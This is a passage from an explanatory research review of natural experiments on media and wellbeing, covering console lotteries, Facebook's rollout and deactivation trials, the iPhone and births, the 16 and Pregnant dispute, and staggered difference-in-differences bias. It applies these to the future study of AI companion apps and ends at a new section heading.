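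- for the Switch, 0.18 ÷ 0.60 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points more ownership.

Based on how many entrants had each console, about 72% of PS5 winners and 7% of losers owned one, compared with about 76% of Switch winners and 46% of losers. The estimated effect of owning a Switch is large in large part because it divides the effect of winning by this difference in ownership, which was only about 30 percentage points. The estimate may be too high because the survey asked whether the household had a Switch. A family that won and bought a second one would count as unchanged, and any pleasure from the second console would inflate the estimated effect of owning the first.

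Effects varied between people and between consoles. In a machine-learning analysis that looked for groups with different responses, the Switch appeared to help adolescents and non-gamers most. The PS5 appeared to help men, hardcore gamers and households without children more, and adolescents and women less. Egami and colleagues suggest that families often play the Switch together, whereas a teenager playing a PS5 alone may lead to arguments. But nobody randomly assigned people to a console, and the Switch data come from an earlier survey, so the pandemic or differences in who entered the lotteries might also explain the contrast. The benefit of extra play was smaller beyond three hours a day.

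The same survey shows how misleading the usual comparison can be. When Egami and colleagues ignored the lotteries and related gaming to distress, every significant association linked gaming with slightly more distress, even after many adjustments. Distressed people may play more, which would hide a benefit, as in the town of lonely companion users described at the start.

### How clean the lotteries were

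A lottery has several advantages over a release date. Winners and losers live through the same week, with the same weather and school holidays, so researchers don't have to model the season. Dahl and DellaVigna's estimate changed sign when they modeled it, whereas Egami and colleagues got similar results with and without adjusting for people's characteristics. The lottery data also describe individuals, which avoids the ecological fallacy, and show who got a console. Future winners and losers had similar wellbeing before the lotteries.

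The draws were still an imperfect experiment because people could enter as often as they liked. If each draw gives a 10% chance of winning, someone who enters ten draws has a 65% chance of winning at least once. Winners will therefore include more of the people who badly wanted a console. Egami and colleagues adjusted for the number of entries, but lotteries differed in their odds, and people may have stopped entering once they won. The researchers say that separate data for each draw would have been better.

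Winning the lottery may also cheer people up, and losing repeatedly may annoy them, so part of the measured benefit could come from the lottery result rather than from gaming. The pandemic probably made gaming look better than usual, since there were fewer outings for it to displace. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be higher than they would be in normal times. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Josh McGiff of the University of Limerick noted that the study does not address long-term effects.

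The result also differs from some research on existing players, such as *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre and colleagues, 2022). Both findings could be true, because getting a scarce console during a lockdown is a different change from playing a bit more of a game one already has.

### Launches and waiting lists for AI companions

Like a film release, the launch of a companion app, or of a feature such as a realistic voice, happens on a known date for reasons unrelated to how lonely people felt that week. But film audiences shrink on a predictable schedule, so Dahl and DellaVigna had hundreds of rises and falls to compare. A companion that people like may gain users for months, and researchers could easily confuse that single slow rise with any other trend. Next week's use would also be a poor instrument for this week's, because someone who feels lonely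 in both weeks may talk to the companion more in both.

Waiting lists are more promising, provided that a company admits people at random. Otherwise the first people admitted will be the keenest, if the company goes by order of joining, or the most sociable, if it lets users invite friends. A company also in effect holds a lottery when it releases a feature to a randomly chosen tenth of its accounts or gives away free subscriptions by a draw. Researchers would need a list of everyone eligible, a survey before the draw and one entry per person. This would fix the main weakness of the Japanese data.

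Lotteries for AI companions would also need losers to go without one. People who lost a PS5 draw usually had no PS5, but someone refused one companion can open another, or ChatGPT, in a minute. If winning raised companion use by 65 percentage points, as winning a PS5 draw raised PS5 ownership, a study would need about 3,700 winners and 3,700 losers to detect an effect of 0.10 SD on people whose use changed because of the lottery. If winning raised use by only 20 points, the study would need about 39,000 of each.

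## Launches, bans and paid abstention for smartphones and social media

Unlike a games console, which a person can enjoy alone, a social network is only useful if other people are on it, so its effect on someone depends partly on how many of their friends have joined. Some researchers have followed whole communities as a platform arrived, and others have paid individuals to leave a platform while everyone else stayed.

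### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it added colleges in batches and admitted only people with an email address from one of them. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this staggered opening for a difference-in-differences study, *Social Media and Mental Health*. They worked out launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the newest additions. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a twice-yearly survey of students' health from 2000 to 2008.

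The first stage, meaning the effect of access on use, was unusually large. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access to Facebook had a profile, and a few months later nearly three-quarters of users logged in every day.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to an increase in depression from 25% to 27% of students, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

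The survey did not ask who used Facebook, so the estimate is an average over users and non-users. If Facebook harmed only its users, each became 0.085 ÷ 0.85 = 0.10 SD worse off. If it harmed only the students who stayed away, each became 0.085 ÷ 0.15 = 0.57 SD worse off, which the researchers consider implausible. Facebook may also have harmed both groups.

Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came from unfavourable comparisons with other students. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about their peers' drinking but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. If this explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about the effects of AI companions, which don't show users their peers' social lives.

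Facebook launched first at Harvard and other elite universities and reached most community colleges late. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those in the last group, by about as much as the effect attributed to Facebook. A gap that large makes the parallel-trends assumption harder to believe. If 20% of students are depressed at the elite colleges and 10% at the community colleges, a stressful year that raises both rates by a fifth will bring them to 24% and 12%. Depression then rises by 4 points at the elite colleges and 2 points at the community colleges, even if Facebook has no effect.

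The result also loses significance if either the first or the last group is left out. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, with a standard error of 0.040. This is weaker evidence against the study than it sounds, because with that standard error even a true effect of 0.085 SD would be significant only about 57% of the time. Braghieri and colleagues replied to Eckles, a former Facebook employee, that the first group had Facebook for longest and had more students at risk, so leaving it out should lower the estimate. Eckles answered that a higher risk of mental illness is also a reason to doubt that those students would have followed the same trend as everyone else.

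The study avoids this problem in a second comparison, between students who took the survey at the same college in the same semester but had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, depending on when they started college. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health.

Effects that grow over time can bias studies of staggered launches. Suppose Facebook leaves mental health 0.05 SD worse in its first semester at a college and 0.10 SD worse in its second, and college A gets it one semester before college B. In the semester when B joins, mental health worsens by 0.05 SD at both colleges. A researcher who uses A as the comparison for B finds an effect of zero, although Facebook has harmed both. The standard regression for staggered launches includes many such comparisons. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with newer methods that leave them out, and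 found harm that increased over the first few semesters, where the standard method showed a nearly flat line. A study of a companion app that launches country by country would need to avoid the same comparisons.

### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among the 1,637 people in the analysis, deactivation reduced feelings of depression by 0.09 standard deviations, and people reported spending more time offline with friends and family. All participants used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to deactivate their accounts for $102.

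Two of the same economists then helped run a much larger experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Both groups therefore deactivated, which made it harder for participants to guess what answers the researchers hoped for. Several Meta employees were co-authors, but the unpaid academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

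The payments sharply reduced use. After the first week, 15 to 20% of the six-week groups used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the others. Staying off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result is less certain because it is not statistically significant after adjusting for the 61 outcomes the study tested, most of them political. The largest Instagram effect was for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

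These improvements are small, equivalent on average across the three feelings and two platforms to about one person in 26 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Seven earlier experiments on giving up social media for at least a week had found an average effect of 0.11 SD. Their results ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a study of 140, which is the kind of scatter small samples produce.

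Allcott and colleagues also tracked phone use for more than a quarter of the participants. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and used all of that time on other apps, so the improvement from leaving Instagram probably did not come from seeing friends more. Goodman and colleagues paid participants to cut their use and found larger shifts to offline activities. The 2020 experiment also found larger shifts, but it relied on people's own reports of their time.

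Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and participants had to be willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. People who would refuse that sum may be more attached to the platform or get more out of it.

Blocking the internet on people's phones had much larger effects. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, recruited 467 people who agreed to install an app that cut off all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group began at once, and the other waited two weeks and served as the comparison. Average daily screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes in the first group and from 336 to 322 in the second, so the block reduced it by

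(314 − 161) − (336 − 322) = 139 minutes.

Participants said they spent more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors, and less time watching videos and reading news. They also slept slightly more. After both groups had taken their turn, mental health had improved by 0.56 units and wellbeing by 0.45.

Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the SD of individual changes, whereas Allcott and colleagues used the SD of people's scores. Dividing by the SD of changes gives a larger number, because someone's score usually moves less in two weeks than scores differ between people. If scores two weeks apart have a correlation of 0.8, the SD of the changes is √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63 times the SD of the scores, and 0.56 becomes about 0.35 SD of the scores. Castelo and colleagues also texted participants to ask how they felt at that moment, and during the first two weeks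 the blocked group's mood was 0.33 SD better than the other group's.

An effect of about a third of a standard deviation is still more than five times the effect of leaving Facebook. A larger cut in screen time and more time spent offline could explain some of the gap, and the study's design may explain other parts. Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis covers the 313 who answered all three surveys, and those who dropped out had worse mental health at the start. Participants also knew when they were blocked, and people who volunteer to give up mobile internet may expect to feel better without it.

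People may benefit from using their smartphones less without giving them up completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial that asked some people to give up their smartphones for a week and others to use them for an hour less each day. Both groups felt better than a group that did not change their use, but four months later the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had cut down. A legislature choosing between banning AI companions and capping their use could not assume that the ban would have the larger effect.

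### When one person leaves and when everyone does

All of these trials removed a few people from a network that stayed in place. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured how much that matters in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using a procedure with real money that made it costly to exaggerate. They then asked the same question again, telling students to assume that the other participants at their university had also been asked to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivated together. The table gives the average answers of active users.

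| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| To leave when others have been asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| For everyone to leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The first and last rows seem contradictory, but they compare using the app with different alternatives. Set the value of a world without TikTok at zero. Since the average user would pay $24 to reach that world, using TikTok as things stand is worth −$24. Leaving alone is worse than staying by $55, so being without TikTok while everyone else has it is worth

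−24 − 55 = −$79.

The user would prefer that TikTok did not exist, but stays because using it (−$24) is better than being off it while others stay on (−$79). Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. Students who stayed on a platform they would rather see disappear most often gave the fear of missing out as their reason. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), adds that the average amount students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok rises to $43 when it includes those who don't use the app.

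To check whether students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the thought of others putting down their phones, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which cause little fear of missing out. Users wanted to keep these apps even if everyone else lost them too. The exact sums are less certain, because only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and participants thought there was only about a 45% chance that the collective Instagram deactivation would go ahead.

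One student's use of an app changes what another gets from leaving it, which is called interference. An experiment that pays scattered individuals to quit estimates the effect of being the only one without the app. A ban would remove the app from everyone, and its effect could be larger or have the opposite sign. The Facebook studies allow a rough comparison for mental health. Facebook's launch at colleges, which changed whole communities, raised severe depression by 0.07 SD, while deactivating individual accounts in the 2020 experiment reduced feelings of depression by 0.09 SD. The similar sizes suggest that effects through other people were modest, but the two studies are more than a decade apart and looked at different people.

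An AI companion works just as well if nobody else the user knows has one, so fear of missing out should matter less than it does for social media. Interference could instead arise because people who use companions become less available to their friends. Suppose using a companion raises a person's wellbeing by 0.02 SD, but every 10 percentage points of use among their friends lowers it by 0.01 SD because fewer people want to go out.

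| Share of friends using companions | Wellbeing of a user | Wellbeing of a non-user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.02 SD | 0 | +0.02 SD |
| 60% | −0.04 SD | −0.06 SD | +0.02 SD |

A randomised trial would find a benefit of 0.02 SD in either setting. In the second, everyone is worse off than if companions did not exist, but a trial that assigns companions to scattered individuals could not detect this harm. To detect it, researchers would have to change companion use across whole friendship groups, schools or towns.

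The loss may also be sudden. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, describe a model in which teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. As smartphones get cheaper, a few teenagers move their social lives online with little effect on the rest. Past a certain point, too few people are left to meet, and time together in person drops sharply for everyone. A forecast based on a study that ended before that point would greatly underestimate the change.

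### The iPhone and births

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use their model to explain why teenage births began to fall faster around 2007 in many countries at once. Because smartphones spread almost everywhere in the same few years, timing alone can't separate their effects from those of other changes. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) found variation in iPhone access within the United States. From June 2007 to February 2011, only AT&T customers could use an iPhone, so people in places without AT&T's mobile broadband had little reason to buy one.

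Myers and Hooper compared births in 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90% of residents with births in 1,399 counties where it covered less than 10%. They estimated that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller reductions at older ages. The ranges come from two methods of giving more weight to the uncovered counties that most resembled the covered ones. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimated reductions would account for 33 to 52% of the fall in the general fertility rate between 2007 and 2011.

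AT&T built its network where it expected customers. In the average covered county, 66% of people lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in the average uncovered county. Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, notes that median household income was also much higher in covered counties, at about $74,000 against $56,300. The iPhone arrived just before the Great Recession, and a housing crash that hit cities harder could have reduced births there even if phones had no effect. The two groups were so different that, after one method reweighted the 1,399 uncovered counties, they carried only as much information as 77 counties would.

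Myers and Hooper have a good answer to part of this criticism. If births had fallen wherever mobile networks were good, they should also have fallen more in counties covered by Verizon or Sprint, which did not sell the iPhone until 2011. Myers and Hooper found no such pattern. But the other networks covered different places, so the test cannot fully rule out that the recession was worse in AT&T's territory. In another test, which used a false, earlier launch date for the iPhone, Dowd sees the estimates for teenagers already drifting in the same direction. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts home foreclosures, which would make the recession a likely explanation.

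The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. According to figures Dowd takes from the paper, only 12 to 13% of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone in 2011. If the phone affected only its owners and coverage accounted for all 13 points of ownership, a fall of 3.2 to 6.6% in births requires owners to have had

3.2 ÷ 0.13 = 25% to 6.6 ÷ 0.13 = 51%

fewer births. A partner's phone could matter too. If couples form without regard to who owns an iPhone, about 24% of couples had at least one, and the required reduction falls to between 13% and 27%. Ownership was probably higher in covered counties than nationally, but it was also lower in the years before 2011, when the phone had few of the apps that now fill people's evenings. An effect on friends who did not own one would bring the figure down further, though it is hard to see how one phone in eight could have emptied the places where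 young people met.

The evidence on time with friends is weaker still. Fox News reported from the paper that this time fell by 69% among people aged 15 to 19. Myers and Hooper use national surveys to measure changes in time use, and Dowd objects that they propose less time with friends as a mechanism without testing it. A large national decline fits their explanation, but also any other that kept teenagers at home. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the economist Theodore Joyce, who calls the link between iPhones and births speculative and notes that teenage births had been falling since the 1990s.

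The study's design is therefore more useful than its estimate. Comparing carriers can separate the effect of one device from that of mobile coverage in general, whereas the fixed-line broadband studies could not isolate any single use of the internet. A phone company that included an AI companion in its contracts could create a similar difference between carriers.

### School bans, gaming limits and age rules

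How much researchers can learn from a ban depends on how much it changes people's behaviour. Bans seem to offer a cleaner test in one respect, since a government or head teacher changes the rules for everyone on a known date.

Studies of school phone bans in Norway, England and Florida disagree. Even sound studies could disagree, because bans can change phone use by very different amounts. Suppose pupils spend five hours a day on their phones, one of them at school. A rule against phones in lessons might cut 15 minutes. A rule that locks phones away for the whole school day might cut the full hour, but pupils might make up half of it in the evening, leaving a net cut of 30 minutes. If an hour less a day improved wellbeing by 0.05 SD, the stricter rule would improve it by only 0.025 SD. A study would need about 25,000 pupils in each group to detect that effect, and more in practice, because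 pupils at the same school tend to be similar.

The measured effect of a school ban also depends on the outcome chosen. Grades could rise because pupils pay attention in class, even if their evenings and mood stay the same. Bullying could fall because nobody can film a classmate at lunch. A small effect on wellbeing in one country and a clear effect on grades in another would therefore not contradict each other. School bans also include some of the collective effect that paid abstention leaves out, because they cover a whole friendship group for part of the day.

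China's strict limits on gaming can still make a weak experiment, because children can evade them. Since 2021, companies there may let minors play online games only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, but a child who logs in with a parent's account can keep playing. If the rule cut average play by only three minutes a day, and playing an hour less a day improved wellbeing by 0.05 SD, the average child would gain 0.0025 SD. Even a study of a million children would probably miss an effect that small, and its null result would not be evidence that gaming is harmless. Company records could overstate the fall in play, because play on children's accounts would collapse while the same children kept playing on adults' accounts. Researchers therefore need to measure each child's play across all the accounts the child uses.

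Australia's rule on social media raises the same difficulty. Since December 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The first stage is the change in the hours that children spend on these platforms, including on accounts registered with an adult's age. The number of accounts closed is available early but does not measure this change, because one child may have had three accounts, another may have opened a new one with a false age, and a third may watch the same videos without logging in.

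Even with good data on hours, the rule's effect would be hard to isolate. It began as Australian schools were finishing for the summer, so surveys from November and January would differ even without it. Researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, who have the same holidays. But the two ages share classrooms and friends, and a 16-year-old whose younger friends have left Instagram is affected too. If the rule helped both groups, the difference between them would understate its benefit. Comparing Australian teenagers with those in a similar country avoids this problem, but assumes that trends in the two countries would have been parallel without the rule.

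Waiting longer may help with part of the problem, because it would let researchers study children who grew up with less social media. Children who were 15 when the rule began had already built a social life on these platforms, so they show the effect of losing social media. Those who were 10 may never build one there, but they will show the effect of growing up with less social media only if the rule keeps enough of them off.

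## Testing an estimate against the ways earlier findings reversed

Findings about earlier media have weakened or changed direction because the users and the product changed, because the groups being compared were already following different trends, or because the statistical method subtracted the wrong thing. A reader can check a new estimate for each of these problems.

### When users and the product change

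In 1995 and 1996, Carnegie Mellon University's HomeNet project gave Pittsburgh families computers and internet access. *Internet paradox* (1998) covered 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. People who used the internet more became lonelier and more depressed, talked less with their families and lost touch with friends, although they went online mainly to communicate. According to HealthyPlace's *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace*, each extra hour online per week was associated with a rise in depression of 1% of the scale and a loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66. At that rate, someone online for ten hours a week would lose 27 people, or 41% of the circle.

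Every family in HomeNet got the internet, so the researchers could only compare heavy users with light users, adjusting for how people felt at the start. People who began the study lonely or depressed did not later use the internet more, which is evidence against simple reverse causation but does not rule out a confounder.

The researchers surveyed the families again in February 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) analysed 208 people who had completed two of the three surveys. Heavier internet use was associated with rising depression during the first 12 to 18 months, but with falling depression after that. The association with loneliness also disappeared later. Over the full two to three years, internet use had no detectable effect on social circles or family communication, and only stress still rose with use.

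People may have learned to use the internet better, or the internet itself may have improved. The number of Americans with home access more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so participants could reach more of their friends and relatives online, and instant messaging made this easier. Kiesler and colleagues acknowledge that following the same people cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by studying people who first went online in 1998. If these beginners became lonelier, as the 1995 beginners had, experience would be the likelier explanation; otherwise, it would be a change in the internet.

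The researchers' second study came close to this test. They followed 446 people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television (*Internet Paradox Revisited*, the journal version, gives 406). Heavier internet users gained larger social circles and saw slightly more of their friends and family in person, with small standardised coefficients of 0.09 to 0.15. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people got internet access. The researchers concluded that the internet had probably changed, but this sample also had fewer teenagers, minority households and computer novices than the first. The study also relied on self-reported internet use, which correlated only 0.42 to 0.55 with automatic records where those existed.

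The second study was meant to be a randomised experiment. The researchers offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the others $225 instead. Six months later, 94% of the first group had internet access, but so did 84% of the second. Because the offer raised access by only 10 percentage points, detecting an effect as large as 0.5 SD on the people whose access it changed would take about 6,270 people in each group. The researchers gave up on the experiment and combined the groups.

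The average effect also hid a difference between people. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier. An average like this can change sign without the effect on any individual changing. Suppose an AI companion makes introverts 0.05 SD lonelier and extraverts 0.05 SD less lonely. If 70% of its first users are introverts, the average effect is

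0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.05 = +0.02 SD.

If the app becomes popular and introverts fall to 30% of users, the average becomes −0.02 SD.

A later project, HomeNetToo, gave free computers and internet access to 117 adults in a poor American community and recorded their use for 16 months. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side* reports no effect on wellbeing or social involvement. Participants sent only about three emails a week, probably because few of their friends and relatives were online. That complicates the explanation for HomeNet, whose participants also had few friends online but seemed to be harmed by using the internet. Perhaps the HomeNet families talked to strangers instead, which the HomeNetToo participants almost never did. With only 117 people, the later study could also usually detect only correlations of about 0.26 or larger, and every social effect in the Pittsburgh study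 of computer and television buyers was smaller than that.

For AI companions, researchers can separate the two explanations by recording when each person started and which version of the product they used. They can then compare people who started in different years after the same number of months of use.

### When the trend began before the event

*16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers, began on the American channel MTV in June 2009. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that it reduced teenage births by 4.3% and accounted for 24% of the overall decline in that period. In their first version, they estimated a 5.7% reduction, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

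The two economists used each area's MTV ratings from before the show as an instrument for how many people there watched the show, much as Lindo and colleagues later did for *The Ultimate Fighter*. If the show reduced births, births should have fallen further after June 2009 in areas where people already watched a lot of MTV. They did, but this is evidence about the show's effect only if the parallel-trends assumption holds.

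In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner challenged that assumption with placebo tests, which repeat the analysis as if the show had begun in an earlier year. For some of these false dates, the method found a fall in births before the show existed. In a 2018 paper, they added that trends had differed by ethnic group. From about 2007 to 2009, births fell more slowly among black teenagers and faster among Hispanic teenagers in areas with above-average MTV ratings than they did elsewhere.

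Kearney and Levine (2016), replying under the same main title, argued that a false result in one earlier period does not invalidate a clear break when the show began. In a second reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) pointed out that trends among white teenagers looked parallel and that births to them fell significantly. They also described a placebo test that used only their data from the quarters before the show and set a false launch at the start of 2008.

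| | Coefficient on earlier MTV ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Real launch, mid-2009 | −3.581 | 1.512 |
| False launch, early 2008 | −1.314 | 1.696 |

Kearney and Levine conclude that the second row gives no indication of different trends. The estimate is not statistically significant, but the test was too imprecise to be reassuring. Its minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 1.696 = 4.7, larger than the effect they attribute to the show. If births in the two kinds of area had already been diverging by 3.581, the test would have missed it about 44% of the time.

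The false effect is also larger than it looks. Suppose it came from a steady drift between areas with high and low MTV ratings. In the placebo test, the average quarter after the false launch comes 9 quarters later than the average quarter before it. In the main analysis, the gap is 12 quarters, so the same drift would contribute

−1.314 × 12/9 = −1.75,

or about half the estimated effect of the show. Subtracting it leaves −1.83, with a standard error of about 2.7 if the errors in the two estimates are independent. This does not prove that there was a drift. It shows that the data before the launch cannot rule out one large enough to matter.

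Placebo tests on older data were harder to interpret because the earlier trends were curved. Kearney and Levine therefore point to results from the critics' 2016 paper that allow each area its own curved trend. With this adjustment, the estimate for the real launch is −1.591 and statistically significant. Of 18 false launches, three gave estimates larger in absolute value (−1.787, −1.906 and +2.196), though only one was larger relative to its standard error. The real launch stands out somewhat, but a reader could not confidently pick it out from the 19 estimates without dates. The 18 tests also use overlapping years, so they provide less evidence than 18 tests on separate years would.

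The two sides also disagree about which controls to include. When the critics gave each area its own straight-line trend, the effect on white teenagers was no longer significant. Kearney and Levine object that this leaves too little variation in a period of only 24 quarters. Their objection is reasonable, because a trend fitted partly to quarters after the launch can absorb some of a real effect that builds gradually. But without such trends, the estimate depends on an assumption that the placebo tests could not confirm.

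Evidence about how *16 and Pregnant* might have reduced teenage births did not resolve the dispute. Kearney and Levine found that the show increased Google searches and tweets about contraception and abortion, and they cite viewers who tweeted that it made them want to use birth control. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner found that this association disappeared or turned negative when they included periods without new episodes. The tweets are good evidence that the show affected some viewers, but we can't tell from them how many births it prevented. The show may have reduced teenage births, but the estimated 4.3% reduction is too uncertain to use as a measure of what television can do.

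### When the comparison group has already changed

MTV showed the series everywhere at once, but Facebook reached colleges at different times, which economists call staggered adoption. When adoption is staggered, the standard difference-in-differences regression can mask a growing harm, or even produce an estimate of a benefit when every true effect is a harm. The textbook chapter *Difference-in-differences* describes the method as one of the most widely used of its kind, so this problem could affect many published estimates.

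Suppose a companion app launches in an early city in the second year and in a late city in the third. Nothing else changes loneliness, and the table shows how many points the app adds to it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early city | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late city | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between the first two years, loneliness rises by 1 point in the early city and stays the same in the late one, so difference-in-differences gives the correct answer of 1 − 0 = 1. The next year, the app reaches the late city. Its loneliness rises by 1 point, but loneliness in the early city rises by 2 because the harm there is still growing. Using the early city as the comparison gives

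1 − 2 = −1.

The app appears to reduce loneliness in the late city, even though every effect in the table is an increase. This happens because the method uses the early city's change to estimate what would have happened in the late city without the app, but the app caused all of that change.

With these numbers, the standard regression weights the two comparisons equally, so its estimate is (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0. The true average over the three city-years with the app is (1 + 3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1.67. If the effect in the early city had grown to 4 instead of 3, the second comparison would be 1 − 3 = −2 and the estimate would be −0.5, making the app look beneficial even though it did more harm. If the effect had instead stayed at 1 in the early city, both comparisons would give 1 and the regression would be correct.

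Economists have developed several remedies. Goodman-Bacon's decomposition lists the comparisons inside a regression with their weights, so it would show the −1 in this example. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates a separate effect for each launch group in each period, comparing the group only with places that do not yet have the product. Sun and Abraham do something similar within a regression. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess fit a model to the observations without the product, use it to predict what would have happened without the product in the remaining observations, and subtract the prediction from what did happen.

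By the third year both cities have the app, so none of these methods can estimate its effects in that year without data from a third city that doesn't have it. The methods still rely on parallel trends, so they would not have settled the dispute over *16 and Pregnant*.

### What further tests can catch

A placebo outcome is one that the exposure should not affect but a suspected confounder would. Suppose a companion app launches in a province in the same year that a factory there closes. Researchers could check whether satisfaction with household income fell. If it did, the closure may also explain a rise in loneliness. An outcome that neither the app nor the closure affects, such as the number of people with appendicitis, would be useless. Kendall's comparison with other crimes had a similar weakness because those crimes had little in common with rape in his data. A placebo outcome also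 cannot reveal a confounder that affects only loneliness, and an imprecise result does little to rule out confounding.

Pre-registration means publishing the choice of outcomes, sample and analysis before seeing the results. This makes it harder to test many outcomes and report only the striking ones. The chance of at least one false positive, which was 19% for Nolte's four categories of crime, rises to 40% with ten independent outcomes. Researchers can register a plan before an age limit with a known starting date takes effect, but if they study an old event, they may already know what the data look like. Registering a plan also does not improve a bad comparison group.

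Critics can also report results selectively. Kearney and Levine say they read four full drafts of the critique, and that the latest version left out the tests with curved trends and eight placebo tests that showed no effect. If the critics had registered a plan for the reanalysis, it would be easier to judge whether those omissions mattered.

A specification curve shows the estimates from every defensible combination of controls, samples and methods, arranged from lowest to highest. It reveals when a headline figure depends on one unusual choice, as Kendall's 8,192 regressions did for the size of his estimate. It cannot correct a flaw that all the regressions share. If a thousand versions of the standard regression on the two cities above all used the early city as a comparison, none would recover the true average of 1.67. Researchers also have to decide which specifications are defensible,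 which is what the two sides disputed in the research on *16 and Pregnant*.

### The checks in order

Suppose a paper reports that a companion app, launched in 40 cities over two years, raised average loneliness by 0.02 SD, with a standard error of 0.007. The quickest checks come first, because any one of them may be enough to reject the estimate.

1. Find out who used the app, for how long, and which version. If most were beginners and the company has since replaced the underlying model, the estimate describes people's first months with a product that no longer exists.
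2. Find the first stage and calculate the effect per new user. If the launch raised use by 10 percentage points, the effect is 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.2 SD, which is large but possible. If it raised use by 1 point, the effect is an unbelievable 2 SD. For outcomes that people can count, such as separations, compare the implied total with the number that occurred, as with reported rapes in Norway.
3. See which cities served as comparisons. If some of them already had the app, look for an estimate that uses only cities still waiting for it.
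4. Look at trends before the launch, including how precisely the researchers measured them. If a false launch a year earlier gives 0.008 SD with a standard error of 0.010, the minimum detectable effect is 0.028 SD, and the test could easily miss a drift as large as the whole result.
5. Look for a placebo outcome that responds to the most likely confounder, and judge its precision in the same way.
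6. Compare the paper with its registered plan. If loneliness was one of ten outcomes and the plan did not single it out, a standard error of 0.007 makes the result look more certain than it is.
7. Look at the results from other defensible specifications, including some without any control that rises and falls with the exposure, as computer ownership did in Kendall's data. If most of them fall between 0 and 0.01 SD, a forecast should not start from 0.02.

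## Trials and surveys of people who use AI companions

Researchers have also studied AI companions directly, by assigning people to talk to chatbots or by surveying users over time. The results depend heavily on the study's length. People tend to feel less lonely just after a conversation, but most trials of two to four weeks have found no lasting benefit, and the largest of these trials found harm. Surveys covering a year link heavier use with slightly worse outcomes, though they can't show that companions are the cause.

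### Minutes to a week

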